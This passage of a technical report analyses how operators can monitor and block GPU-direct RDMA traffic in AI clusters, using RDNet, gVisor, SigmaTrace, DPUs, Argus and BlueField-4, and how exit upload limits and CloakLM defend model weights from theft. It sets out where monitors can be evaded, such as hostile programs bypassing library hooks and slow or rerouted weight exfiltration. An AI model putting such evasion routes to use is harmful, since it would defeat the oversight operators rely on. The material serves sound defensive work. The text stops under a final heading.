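When the CPU issues the requests, NCCL and similar libraries usually pass them to a common library called libibverbs. A monitor there also covers programs that don't use NCCL. You, Seo and colleagues, in *RDNet*, a paper for the INFOCOM 2026 conference, built such a monitor for containers. It works like this:

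1. Before a container starts, RDNet finds the relevant functions in the container's copy of the library and adds jumps to its own code.
2. When the program calls one of these functions, RDNet reads the details. For a send request, these include the type of operation, the size and the remote address.
3. RDNet compares the call with the operator's rules. If the call breaks a rule, RDNet either returns an error or kills the program.
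4. Otherwise, it stores the details under the container's and process's numbers and lets the call go ahead.
5. When the call returns, RDNet checks whether it succeeded and discards the record if it did not.

Ordinary eBPF probes could do the same from inside the kernel. But each call would then have to enter the kernel and return, which takes 2 to 4 microseconds, about as long as a small RDMA transfer. RDNet avoids this by running its eBPF programs in the application's own process.

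You and colleagues tested it on two servers joined by a 40-gigabit Ethernet link, with ConnectX-4 cards. They measured tail latency, the time that the slowest transfers take, and the throughput of RDMA writes from a single thread:

| Monitoring | Average increase in tail latency | Message size that filled the link |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Just over 1 KB |
| Kernel probes on setup calls only | Almost none | Just over 1 KB |
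| RDNet on all calls | Under 5% | 4 KB |
| Kernel probes on all calls | 23.3% | More than 8 KB |

RDNet could inspect at most 1.3 million calls per second in one thread, which is why it slowed small messages. With four threads, the test program filled the link with 1 KB messages. The limit should matter little for large transfers even on faster cards, though nobody has tested RDNet at 400 gigabits per second. A card running at that speed and sending NCCL's 512 KiB pieces needs about 95,000 send requests per second, although the program's repeated checks for completed transfers also count towards the limit.

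#### Two rules in action

The first demonstration limited how many connections a container could open. Without a limit, a malicious client repeatedly opened connections to a server program and never finished the exchange. The server created a notification channel for each connection. After 1,017 connections, it could create no more and stopped accepting clients. RDNet's rule allowed the client five queue pairs, and RDNet killed the client when it tried to exceed that number.

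The kernel driver creates every queue pair, so You et al.'s claim that the kernels on both sides could not see the excess requests is too strong if taken literally. The hosts lacked a tool that counted them for each container. The limit of 1,017 is just below 1,024, a common Linux limit on the files a process can have open, and each notification channel counts as an open file. The kernel may therefore have refused the next channel itself, although You et al. attribute the limit to the RDMA library.

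In the second demonstration, RDNet let a client of a small database read the server's memory but returned an error each time the client tried to write to it. Because RDNet works on the reader's side, an operator who installed it in every container could also log RDMA reads, which the host that holds the data cannot record.

#### What RDNet does not cover

None of the tests used GPU memory. RDNet's rules on sends, reads and writes should still work for GPU memory when the CPU issues the requests, because RDNet reads the details of a request, which look the same wherever the buffer is. RDNet may not count GPU buffers that a program registers through dma-buf, because the published list of monitored functions includes the standard function for registering memory but not the separate one for dma-buf. It would also miss GPU-initiated transfers, because code on the GPU doesn't call the library.

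RDNet is meant to restrain hostile programs, but You et al. assume that the attacker controls only a program inside a container and that the host and its kernel are trustworthy. RDNet's code is in that program's memory, where the attacker might alter it, so software on the host checks that the code is intact and kills the container if it is not. You et al. describe this check but report no test of it.

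They also use a kernel filter to block setup commands that do not come through the library, but they do not explain how the filter would distinguish those commands from the library's own. For the transfers themselves, they rely on the library being hard to replace. This is a weaker safeguard than a permission check, particularly because libraries for GPU-initiated networking already contain code that writes requests directly to the card.

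RDNet can also move ordinary TCP traffic between containers onto RDMA, which as much as doubled throughput in the tests. The data then skips most of the kernel's network stack, so firewall rules in the skipped part would probably no longer apply to it. Administrators choose which connections RDNet moves.

### The kernel driver used for setup

A program needs the kernel driver to create queue pairs or register memory, so a monitor at the driver doesn't depend on which library the program uses. gVisor, Google's container sandbox, runs each container on a substitute kernel that sits between the program and the driver. This kernel handles the program's system calls and passes on only what it has to.

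gVisor's *RDMA Support* describes a proxy in this substitute kernel that handles the program's commands to the RDMA driver. The proxy gives the program access only to the RDMA devices that the container's configuration lists. Programs and libraries, including NCCL, run without changes. Once setup is complete, the network card moves data directly to and from GPU memory, and the proxy takes no part in the transfers. It should therefore add almost nothing to their cost, but it also can't log them.

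The proxy protects the host from the program, but gVisor's documentation describes no rules about which machines a program may connect to. An operator could add such rules to the proxy, because a program normally has to give the driver the other machine's address when it connects a queue pair. The rules would apply even if the program had replaced its libraries. But once the proxy allowed a connection, it could not limit how much data the program sent over that connection.

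Several restrictions limit where operators can use the proxy:

- It supports only NVIDIA's Mellanox cards and Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA).
- The host needs Linux 5.12 or later, because direct GPU transfers work only through dma-buf. A cluster that still depends on nvidia-peermem cannot use the proxy for them.
- The sandbox can hold only one container. Kubernetes often groups several containers in a unit called a pod, and gVisor does not yet support pods in which the RDMA devices belong to an application container instead of the pod's root container.
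- gVisor cannot save a sandbox that uses RDMA and restore it later.

gVisor also keeps ordinary internet traffic from the sandbox off the RDMA cards' network interfaces. This has a benefit for monitoring, because the program's ordinary traffic has to use another interface, where the usual firewall and capture tools still work.

### The doorbell

When a GPU starts a transfer itself, it calls no library and makes no system call, but it must still write to the network card's doorbell register. Baydamirli and Unat built SigmaTrace around this fact, and the SC26 supercomputing conference accepted their paper on it.

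During setup, a program obtains the page that contains the doorbell, registers it with CUDA and asks CUDA for an address through which the GPU can write to it. SigmaTrace intercepts these calls and, for the last one, returns the address of an ordinary 4 KB page in host memory. The GPU writes to this page as if it were the doorbell. A CPU thread watches the page, records each write and copies the value to the real doorbell. If the GPU rings several times before the thread wakes up, no requests are lost, because each value includes a running count.

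SigmaTrace also has to copy the request itself, usually from GPU memory, to find the operation type, remote address and size. To save time, it normally starts the copy and forwards the doorbell without waiting for the copy to finish. About every 128 requests, it waits for the copies to finish and reads them together.

This order is fine for a performance tool, but a tool that blocks transfers would have to read each request before forwarding it. Otherwise, the card could carry out dozens of requests before the tool read them. SigmaTrace can be set to read requests first, but this adds overhead, which Baydamirli and Unat did not measure. A blocking tool would also have to ensure that the card carried out exactly the request the tool had checked.

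The recovered requests include remote keys, so an operator should protect the trace files as carefully as the keys, at least while the job runs. SigmaTrace does not copy the payload, so its records can show that a GPU sent 10 gigabytes to a certain machine but not what the data contained.

#### The delay for each request

Baydamirli and Unat measured SigmaTrace's overhead on one server with four A100 GPUs. They turned off NVLink transfers and made all four GPUs share one ConnectX-5 card, which put far more load on the card than a normal server would. Forwarding the doorbell made each operation take 2–4% longer. Reading the requests as well raised this to 22–46%. The increase was largest for a round trip, where SigmaTrace delays the message in both directions.

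The lower percentages are small partly because the operations were already slow. Most took 15 to 20 microseconds, so forwarding added roughly 0.3 to 0.8 microseconds. On the H200 system described earlier, a small write took about 4 microseconds. If forwarding added the same delay there, it would be 7 to 20% of the total.

They also traced a complete program, a search through a social network with 4.8 million members, on the same number of GPUs. SigmaTrace recorded 2.7 million doorbell writes in 114 MB and slowed the program by 11.5%. The trace showed that one GPU sent most of the early traffic while the others waited. NVIDIA's own profiler, Nsight Systems, showed only four solid blocks of activity.

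#### Large clusters and trace sizes

SigmaTrace can also record requests from the CPU, by intercepting calls to the RDMA library. All of its large-scale tests used this method, so they do not establish what doorbell interception would cost on a large cluster. On 128 H100 GPUs, the overhead was as low as 1.3% for AllReduce. The table shows how it varied with the level of detail:

| Mode | What it records | Overhead, 1 MB messages | Overhead, 128 MB messages | Trace size, 1 MB and 128 MB messages |
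|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Total traffic between each source and destination | Under 1.5% | Under 2% | 3.5 MB and 3.5 MB |
| Simple | Most operations, with times | Under 1.5% | Under 2% | 1.7 GB and 11 GB |
| Full | All supported events | 8–13% | Under 2% | 13 GB and 81 GB |

On an AMD system with 1,024 GPUs, the overhead stayed under 2% in every mode.

At about 40 bytes per event, the traces would produce about 330 gigabytes a day for a 400-gigabit card running at full speed, with one record for each 512 KiB piece. A cluster could store that for a short time. Small messages would be much harder to log. NVSHMEM reached 250 million per second on the H200 system, and at that rate the log would grow by 10 gigabytes every second.

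Collecting only totals adds far less overhead and may be enough for many security purposes. Baydamirli and Unat used the aggregate mode on four servers running the language model DeepSeek-V3. They measured how much each server sent to each of the others and found that the busiest sent 2.13 times as much as the least busy. An operator could use the same measurements to notice a server that sends an unusual amount or sends to a machine outside the job.

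SigmaTrace loads with the program and runs with the program's permissions, so it works only if the job cooperates. It can intercept functions in libraries that the program loads separately, but not functions built into the program itself. Its doorbell interception supports only NVIDIA GPUs with Mellanox cards, so it does not yet cover the GPU-initiated networking that NCCL 2.31 added for Amazon's EFA cards.

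### Keeping packet headers in the kernel

With device memory TCP, included in Linux since version 6.12, the payload of an ordinary TCP connection goes to GPU memory while the kernel still manages the connection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Memory TCP*, the network card puts each incoming packet's header in host memory, where the kernel processes it as usual, and its payload in a GPU buffer that the program has shared through dma-buf. The program then makes a normal system call to receive the data, and the kernel returns the position and size of each piece in the buffer. Programs can also send data from GPU memory with device memory TCP.

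An operator therefore keeps much of what is lost with RDMA. The kernel has the addresses, ports and length of every packet, and an audit log can record the program's system calls. This uses CPU time, because the host has to process every packet's headers. With the 8,244-byte packets that Google recommends for its version, a 400-gigabit link carries about 6 million packets per second.

#### What a firewall can still do

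A kernel firewall can still allow or refuse device memory traffic by address, port or connection, because all of that information is in the headers. It can't inspect the payload. In the patch that introduced this behaviour, Almasry (2024) marked such packets as unreadable and shortened packet captures to the part in host memory. Tools such as tcpdump therefore record the headers but not the content. (Some payload can still end up in host memory when the card fails to split a packet at the right place.)

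In Almasry's patch, a function that reads through a packet's contents stops at the unreadable part and returns no error. A rule that blocks packets containing a certain phrase would therefore probably find no match and let them through. An operator with such rules would have to keep the connections they cover off device memory or inspect the content somewhere else.

Rules that change headers did not work at first because the 2024 code refused to modify any part of a packet with an unreadable payload. A rule that set a packet's priority reduced throughput to zero. Almasry's *net* (2025) fixed this in June by removing the unnecessary check. On a kernel without the fix, an existing firewall rule could stop a job's traffic entirely, and an administrator might be tempted to remove the rule.

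#### Google's version

Google Cloud offers a similar system, GPUDirect-TCPX, on some of its servers with H100 GPUs. Google Cloud's *Maximize GPU network bandwidth in Standard mode clusters* explains how to set it up on GKE, its Kubernetes service. The network cards split headers from payloads, and each card connects to a separate virtual network with its own firewall rules. Google's sample rule allows all TCP and UDP ports from a chosen range of addresses, so operators who want to restrict ports have to write their own rule.

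GKE passes these cards straight through to the job and does not apply its built-in eBPF networking to their traffic. Network policies that GKE enforces with eBPF therefore probably have no effect on that traffic, although the virtual network's rules would still apply. Google also requires each job to use all the GPUs and extra network cards on a server, so two tenants' jobs can't share one server's GPU network.

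Google has moved away from this design on newer machines. GPUDirect-TCPXO, for another type of H100 server, doubles the bandwidth by moving TCP off the host, according to Google Cloud's *networking overview*. With TCPXO, the host's kernel probably no longer processes the headers. Google's servers with H200 and B200 GPUs use GPUDirect RDMA, and GKE versions from 1.34 onwards don't support GPUDirect-TCPX. Device memory TCP, which keeps the headers in the kernel, remains available in Linux.

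### Cooperative and enforced monitoring

A monitor can bind a hostile program only if the program cannot change it and cannot reach the network card without passing it. Few of these tools meet both conditions:

| Tool | Records GPU-initiated transfers? | What it can block | Does it bind a hostile program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL Inspector | No | Nothing | No, because the job loads it |
| RDNet | No | Library calls, including individual CPU requests | Partly, because the host checks that its code is intact |
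| gVisor's RDMA proxy | No, only their setup | Access to devices and unsupported setup commands | Yes, for setup |
| SigmaTrace | Yes | Nothing | No, because it runs with the job's permissions |
| Kernel firewall with device memory TCP | Does not apply | Connections and packets, by header | Yes, if the program has no RDMA device |

The last two columns assume that the operator controls the host's kernel. If a tenant controls it, as in many rented virtual machines, the operator has to rely on the network card or the switches instead.

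The administrator can enforce a refusal to map the doorbell. But the CPU thread that then rings the doorbell normally belongs to the program, so refusing the mapping does not guarantee an accurate log. That guarantee would require privileged software to control the doorbell and forward requests for both the CPU and the GPU. SigmaTrace does not provide this protection, but its measurements give a rough idea of how much overhead it might add.

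Cooperative logs are still useful for security. Many operators run their own jobs and worry more about mistakes, or a fault in one program, than about a job designed to deceive them. An operator can also compare the logs with the network card's traffic counters, which the kernel reads from the card. If the card sent 500 gigabytes in an hour and the jobs' logs account for 300, something sent the other 200 without logging it.

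That comparison works only if the logs are nearly complete. A tool that misses a third of operations would cause constant false alarms. ncclsee or SigmaTrace's aggregate mode could leave a much smaller gap between the logs and the counters. The comparison also can't detect a transfer that a program logs under a false description, because neither the logs nor the counters contain the transferred data.

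## What can network cards and switches observe and block?

When a tenant controls the host's kernel, or a program can bypass the monitors there, the operator's next place to check transfers is the network card. Every direct transfer that leaves the server over the network passes through the card, whether a CPU or a GPU requested it. This includes RDMA reads, which the host holding the data cannot log.

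An ordinary network card can apply rules to traffic, but an administrator on the host can usually change them. A DPU is a stronger checkpoint because the operator can set rules on the card's own processors that nobody on the host can change.

Neither kind of card handles transfers between GPUs over NVLink or through a PCIe switch inside the server. In rack-scale systems such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink also connects GPUs in different servers, so some traffic between servers never reaches a network card either. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes a controller that isolates tenants separately on Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, where BlueField DPUs handle the Ethernet part.

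### What each mechanism records

| Mechanism | Volumes | Endpoints | Headers | Payload | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card's traffic sniffer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware counters | Yes, for each port | No | No | No | No |
| Flow rules | Yes, for each rule with a counter | Yes, if the rule names them | Compared with the rule, not stored | No | Yes |
| Switch mirroring | Yes, for the copied traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the switch cuts it off | No |
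| InfiniBand traps | No | Those of a rejected packet | A few fields | No | No, but the device has already dropped the packet |

NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* explains how to capture RDMA traffic by running tcpdump on the RDMA device instead of the ordinary network interface. Because tcpdump runs on the host, the capture puts a copy of the payload in host memory, even if the original went straight to a GPU.

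NVIDIA warns that the sniffer can slow the traffic, but doesn't say by how much. The capture program may also fall behind, as tcpdump did in Hintze's tests at much lower speeds. The sniffer is better suited to examining one suspicious connection for a few seconds than to continuous monitoring. A tenant with administrator rights on the host could turn it off.

On InfiniBand, the operator can collect traffic and error counts without logging in to any host. According to NVIDIA's security guide, a performance manager sends requests across the network, and an agent in each card and switch replies with its statistics. A key protects these requests and can stop others from resetting the counters. The switch port connected to a server should count the same traffic as the server's card, so a mismatch gives the operator reason to suspect the card.

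**Flow rules.** A flow rule specifies what the card does with packets whose headers match a pattern, such as forwarding, counting or dropping them. The card's hardware applies the rule, so the packets don't have to wait for the card's processors.

Firewalls often distinguish programs by port number, but this does not work for RoCE v2, the current version of RoCE, because all its packets go to port 4791. The headers include the receiver's queue pair number, but that changes whenever a program opens a new connection. In practice, flow rules are most useful for restricting which machines may exchange data. A rule can confine a training job to its own 16 servers, but it does not check what they send each other.

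**Switch mirroring.** A switch can copy packets from chosen ports to a port with a monitoring system attached. Nothing on the server can turn this off. A 400-gigabit link carries up to 400 gigabits per second in each direction, so copying all traffic on a busy link takes two monitoring ports of the same speed. Operators can instead copy a random sample of packets, or only the first part of each one.

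Random packet samples reveal less about RDMA than about ordinary traffic. A 512 KiB write is split into 128 packets of 4 KiB, and only the first contains the memory address, length and remote key. A sample therefore shows which machines exchange data and roughly how much, but rarely which buffer the data came from or went to. A switch that could select the first packet of each write would provide a much better log.

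An InfiniBand trap is a message that a card or switch sends to the subnet manager to report a problem. If a management packet arrives with the wrong management key, the device drops it and can send a "Bad M_Key" trap. Devices respond similarly to a datagram with the wrong queue key, but the alert also goes to a monitoring system. On the type of connection that RDMA reads and writes use, the hardware drops messages with unexpected values and records the event.

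Collecting traps takes few resources because they should be rare. But a program that copies data out over a permitted connection triggers no trap, because it breaks no rule.

A request with the wrong management key also starts a timer. If the subnet manager does not respond before the timer runs out, the device stops enforcing the key so that a replacement manager can take over. An operator can turn off the timer, but a failed subnet manager is then harder to replace.

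### A DPU that the host cannot manage

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) is a deployment guide for servers whose users the operator does not trust. Each server has a BlueField-3 card, which appears to the host as an ordinary network card. The operator manages the card over a separate network, through the card's own management controller. Software on the card routes all the server's traffic, so the host can reach the network only by routes the operator allows.

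The guide's example has two such servers and shows how fast RDMA and TCP traffic passes between them. These performance demonstrations are not evidence that the barrier would hold against a hostile tenant. In the example, the DPU is also each server's only connection for user traffic. Many AI servers have separate cards for GPU traffic, and a DPU's rules would not affect traffic that it does not carry.

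#### What Argus monitors

The same deployment includes Argus, a program on the DPU that looks for signs of an attack on the host. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that Argus reads the host's memory by DMA and interprets the kernel's records. Argus needs no software on the host, so an attacker who takes over the host has no monitoring program there to switch off.

Argus reports new processes, open files, containers and TCP connections. It can raise an alert when a TCP connection carries more data than a set limit, or when a container runs a program that was not in its original image. NVIDIA's list of alerts and events includes none for RDMA transfers or GPU memory. The TCP data limit, for example, would not apply to a model sent by GPUDirect RDMA.

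Argus could still make the logs from cooperative tools more reliable. It raises an alert if a process loads a library that is missing from the container image or differs from the copy there. An operator who requires jobs to use a particular communication library could therefore detect a replacement. This works only if the operator controls the image, since a tenant who supplies it can include any library.

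Using Argus also weakens isolation inside the server. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, the host's IOMMU must be in passthrough mode or, on servers without virtual machines, off. In passthrough mode, devices that the host itself controls can reach all of main memory. Argus needs this access, but the setting also gives it to the host's other devices.

Argus has other limits:

- It scans at intervals, so it could miss a process that starts and ends between two scans.
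- NVIDIA has tested it on only one family of hypervisors, KVM.
- The service guide lists support for x86 processors only, with Arm planned. NVIDIA's newer Vera CPUs are Arm processors.
- It should not be able to read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine.

NVIDIA describes Argus as having no overhead, but the service guide contains no measurements of its speed or of how many attacks it detects.

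In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Can the DPU Arm Directly Access GPU Memory on the Same Host?*, an NVIDIA employee said that the DPU's processors can access GPU memory, but that the company had no documentation or sample code for this. A monitor on the DPU would also have to interpret the data it read. Argus can interpret the Linux kernel's records because their layout is known, but each AI program arranges its GPU memory differently.

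### BlueField-4 and the GPU network

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers show why a DPU alone does not cover GPU traffic. Each server has one BlueField-4 DPU, which connects it to storage, users and other services at 800 gigabits per second. The GPUs exchange data with other servers through ConnectX-9 cards, over four paths of 1.6 terabits per second each. By these figures, 89% of the server's 7.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth bypasses the DPU.

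NVIDIA addressed this in Scale-In, a design for securing and managing AI data centres with its BlueField-4 DPU. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) dates the design's introduction to August. Through a part of the design called Astra, the DPU collects measurements from the ConnectX-9 cards and sends them rules, which the cards enforce on GPU traffic. NVIDIA claims that tenant software cannot disable or bypass these controls. For that to be true, each ConnectX-9 has to refuse changes from the host it is plugged into.

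ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives NVIDIA's reasons for this arrangement. Without it, the operator can isolate the DPU's own traffic from the tenant but not the traffic between GPUs. Giving every network card its own processor and memory would also solve this, but NVIDIA estimates that doing so would use four times as much power.

The DPU could not inspect all the GPU traffic in software, even if the other cards sent it copies. The server's connections carry 900 gigabytes per second at full speed, while ServeTheHome lists BlueField-4's memory bandwidth as 275 gigabytes per second. Astra can therefore extend rules and counters to the GPU network, but not full content inspection.

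The evidence so far comes from NVIDIA. At the Hot Chips conference, it presented a chart in which bandwidth rose in proportion to the number of cards. A live demonstration showed a BlueField-4 monitoring traffic on all the ConnectX-9 cards in a server. Neither showed whether a tenant could evade the rules. Gilad Shainer, who heads networking at NVIDIA, told an interviewer that BlueField-4 collects telemetry "from everything, from memory, from storage". His claim about memory goes further than the Argus documentation, which covers the host's kernel records but not GPU memory.

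### Encryption and capture on BlueField-2

Diamond's 2022 thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology provides independent measurements, though on older hardware. It tested BlueField-2 cards on a 100-gigabit link between two workstations, using ordinary memory instead of GPU memory.

The cards could encrypt RoCE v2 traffic with IPsec at nearly 86 gigabits per second, only slightly slower than without encryption. Other results were much lower:

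| Traffic and method | Highest rate |
|---|---|
| RoCE v2, IPsec in the card's hardware | Nearly 86 Gbps |
| Ordinary Ethernet, IPsec in the card's hardware | Under 5 Gbps |
| Ordinary Ethernet, encryption on the card's processors | Just under 10 Gbps |
| Ordinary Ethernet, same software with encryption left out | Just over 40 Gbps |

Ordinary traffic was slow even with hardware encryption because the setup first sent it through the Linux kernel on the card, which RoCE traffic skipped. The thesis is about securing InfiniBand, but the fast RoCE result does not apply to native InfiniBand because its packets lack the IP addresses that IPsec needs.

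Diamond tested monitoring by passing traffic between the two workstations through an earlier BlueField card in a third. With the usual software switch and tcpdump, the monitoring system missed most of the packets. Testpmd, which uses the DPDK libraries to handle packets without going through the kernel, dropped hardly any and forwarded RoCE traffic at up to about 70 gigabits per second. Kernel bypass can therefore also help a network monitor keep up with traffic.

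However, Testpmd only forwards packets. Diamond expected a traffic analyser built the same way to be about as fast, but did not build one. An analyser has to do some work on each packet, so 70 gigabits per second is better read as an upper limit for that machine. Recording packets is harder still. Diamond notes that a capture at 100 gigabits per second quickly uses up memory and storage. At that rate, a one-terabyte drive would be full in 80 seconds.

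### Packet inspection in an open RDMA card

*RoCE BALBOA*, the research card from 2025, inspects content in hardware instead of software. It uses a small neural network to classify incoming data as ordinary or as a possible malicious program. The network was trained on compiled malware and on common file types, such as images, text and tables.

The card copies each incoming payload to the neural network while the rest of the hardware processes the packet. The neural network takes 44 nanoseconds for each 64-byte piece, less time than the packet spends in the rest of the hardware, so inspection adds no delay. The designers measured no loss of speed on a 100-gigabit link.

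The network recognized 97.83% of packets that consisted entirely of executable code, and 89.35% when the code was only part of a larger message. The card flags suspicious packets instead of dropping them. The flag can alert software on the host, which then decides what to do. If the host is untrusted, the card would have to block the packet itself or alert the operator directly.

These detection rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which the paper doesn't give. At 100 gigabits per second, a card receives about 3 million 4 KiB packets every second. If the network flagged one in 1,000 harmless packets, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms per second.

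The test also did not cover data leaving a cluster. The neural network examines incoming data, and its training data did not include model weights. Whether a similar network could recognize outgoing weights is untested. Weights might be hard to distinguish from the updates that GPUs exchange during normal training, since both are long runs of numbers. The designers tested direct transfers to a GPU separately.

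*RoCE BALBOA* shows that a card has room for packet inspection. Inspection used 4.2% of the main logic units on the programmable chip, and the whole RDMA system used 3.4%. The design also includes a sniffer that captures 100-gigabit traffic in both directions and can leave out the payload to save space. Operators cannot add packet inspection to the hardware of most commercial cards, because manufacturers keep those designs closed.

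### What 1,024 cards send in a day

Recording all the network traffic in a large cluster would be impractical. A 400-gigabit card sends up to 50 gigabytes per second, so a cluster with 1,024 of them can send 51.2 terabytes per second, or about 4.4 exabytes a day. Storing one day of that would take about 147,000 drives of 30 terabytes each. Real clusters do not send at full speed all day, but even a tenth of this rate would fill about 14,700 drives a day.

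The amount of data falls quickly as the operator keeps less detail. The estimates below assume full speed, 4 KiB packets with 54 bytes of headers, and RDMA writes of 512 KiB:

| What the operator keeps | Data per day |
|---|---|
| Every packet in full | 4.4 exabytes |
| The headers of every packet | 58 petabytes |
| One 40-byte record for each write | 340 terabytes |
| The headers of one packet in 10,000 | 5.8 terabytes |
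| Two 8-byte counters per card, every second | 1.4 gigabytes |

Even a sparse sample of packets can reveal a large transfer. A 140-gigabyte model takes about 34 million packets, so a sample of one in 10,000 would include about 3,400 of them, which would be easy to notice if they went to a machine outside the job. A one-megabyte file takes only 244 packets, so the sample has about a 2% chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for stolen models, but it would usually miss stolen passwords or encryption keys.

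Sampling is much less useful when the copy goes to a destination the job normally uses, because it would be as easy to overlook as it is in the card's traffic totals. The operator would have to inspect the payload to find the copy, and couldn't do so if the program encrypted it.

Full inspection is more realistic at a few points with less traffic, such as the links that leave the cluster. NVIDIA (2026) uses this approach in Sentry, a security system for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). Software on a BlueField-4 card, which sits on the only path between the agent and the model, decrypts the agent's requests and checks them against the operator's rules. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Sentry inspects requests to a model, not RDMA transfers between GPUs, so it does not show that the same inspection would work at the speed of a GPU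 network.

An inspection point is useful only if traffic cannot go around it, so the operator also needs flow rules or network partitions that block every other route out of the job, including routes through the storage network.

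## How do direct transfers affect model theft and outside inspection of AI clusters?

Direct transfers let a program copy a large AI model from one server to another in seconds, without the data passing through host memory. A thief still has to get the copy out of the cluster. How long that takes depends mostly on the bandwidth of the cluster's outbound connection, so GPUDirect hardly changes it.

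Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model without paying to train it.

### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At full speed, with no overhead, copying them takes this long:

| Route | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
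| Eight network cards in one server | 3,200 Gb/s | 2.5 seconds |
| One network card | 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds |
| Exit from the cluster | 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| Exit from the cluster | 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days |

With a 1 Gb/s link out of the cluster, the 20 seconds of transfer inside it are 0.25% of the total time. If staging through host memory doubled them to 40 seconds, the total would rise by only another 0.25%. Turning GPUDirect off would therefore barely delay a theft, but it would route the data through host memory, where software on the host could inspect it.

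Transfer size is also a poor sign of theft inside the cluster, however fast the inspection tools are. When an operator starts a model on another group of servers, those servers need a full set of weights, so a 1 TB transfer is routine. A monitor that reported every transfer of that size would mostly report ordinary work. But at the exit of a cluster that answers users' questions, the normal traffic is text, so a terabyte going to one unfamiliar address has no obvious innocent explanation.

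### Limits at the exit

An operator can go further and limit uploads so that copying out the weights would take too long. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that weights differ from most secrets, such as source code or emails, because the files are so large. A cap on total uploads might therefore stop a thief who had taken over every inference server (the machines that run the model for users), while the service kept working. Redwood Research says this depends on the numbers, but that such a limit is relatively simple to enforce.

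A 10 Mb/s exit appears to be enough for a small text service. A token, the unit in which language models produce text, is about four bytes long, so the exit can carry about 312,000 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, about 6,000 people could read replies at the same time. Sending each token separately adds packaging data that can be much larger than the text, so the operator would want to add it after the text has passed through the limited exit.

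They look worse for a very large service. Serving a million simultaneous readers would take 160 such exits, each on a cluster with its own copy of the model. A thief who controlled all 160 clusters could take a different part of the weights from each and have the whole model in 83 minutes. The limit works much better against someone who has broken into only a few clusters.

Several other things reduce the protection:

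- **Compression.** Rounding each parameter to four bits halves the file, at some cost in quality. The 9.3 days become 4.6.
- **Small models.** A model with 8 billion one-byte parameters would leave through the 10 Mb/s exit in under two hours.
- **Large outputs.** A service that produces video needs a much faster exit than one that produces text.
- **Slow thefts.** If ordinary replies fill 80% of the 10 Mb/s exit, a thief could use the rest and finish in 46 days without displacing any of them.

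The last case shows that a speed limit works only if the operator also discovers the break-in before the copy is complete. A daily allowance can be more practical than a fixed speed limit because it permits short bursts when many users arrive at once. At an average of 10 Mb/s, the allowance would be 108 GB a day, and the thief would still need more than nine days to finish the copy.

A reader's comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that people have independently invented the idea many times. Another comment describes a related technique, in which the operator tracks the ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic and shuts down the connection if the ratio suddenly changes.

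Exit limits protect only large files. A follow-up by the research organisation RAND to its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) distinguishes weights, which developers can keep on a few secured servers, from insights about how to build a model, which are also in code, documents and people's heads. These insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and 10 Mb/s is more than enough to carry either.

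### Where the exit is

Direct transfers matter most when deciding which machines to put behind the bandwidth limit. Suppose the inference servers have a 10 Mb/s exit, but their RDMA network also reaches a backup server with a 100 Gb/s connection to the outside. A thief could bypass the slow exit by moving the weights to the backup server in 20 seconds and out of the building in another 80.

Any machine that can receive the weights over the fast network therefore has to be behind the same exit limit. Network partitions and the rules on cards and switches determine which machines can receive them, so the limit depends on the isolation inside the cluster. The limit also has to cover the storage and management networks, and a device separate from the servers should enforce it. A fixed hardware limit slows a theft even if nobody has noticed it.

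### CloakLM: scattering the weights in GPU memory

An exit limit does nothing against a thief who is already outside it, such as another customer of the same data centre or a technician who can open the server. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, propose a defence for a company that runs its model on rented GPUs. They assume that the company can trust its own operating system, drivers and GPUs, but not the hardware and machines around them. The attacker could be in one of three positions:

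- Another tenant's virtual machine or another host, which reaches GPU memory over a shared network or the PCIe bus.
- Another tenant's GPU, connected to the same NVLink or RDMA network.
- A person with physical access, who attaches a recording device to the bus or the GPU.

In each position, the attacker gets raw bytes without the records that show where each part of the model is stored. The attacker can easily do without those records, because ordinary serving software stores the weights in long contiguous stretches of memory, in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can read GPU memory by using idle bus capacity.

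CloakLM breaks up this order in software. It loads the model's layers in a random sequence and spreads each one over randomly chosen 2 MB pages of GPU memory. The program keeps using the same virtual addresses, and CUDA translates them to the new pages, so the model runs as before. CloakLM can move the pages again while the model is running. It also fills idle capacity on the PCIe bus with meaningless traffic, which leaves less bandwidth for anyone copying memory over the bus.

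Jain and colleagues tested it on L40S GPUs using three language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For the bus-recording attack, they used a small image-type neural network that sorts inputs into two classes.

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 address ranges on neighbouring pages | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Most they could rebuild from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | At most 64 MB |
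| Accuracy of the small network rebuilt from bus traffic | About 90% | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Time to copy 48 GB over the bus | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

For the third test, they logged the transfers in software and reconstructed what a recording device would have captured, rather than recording a real bus. They did not test an attack from a neighbouring GPU.

CloakLM caused little slowdown. Text generation was not measurably slower, and rearranging the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The meaningless traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of the 30-billion-parameter model. Performance stayed stable when CloakLM rearranged the pages every 1,500 steps, but dropped when it did so more often.

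#### How strong is the protection?

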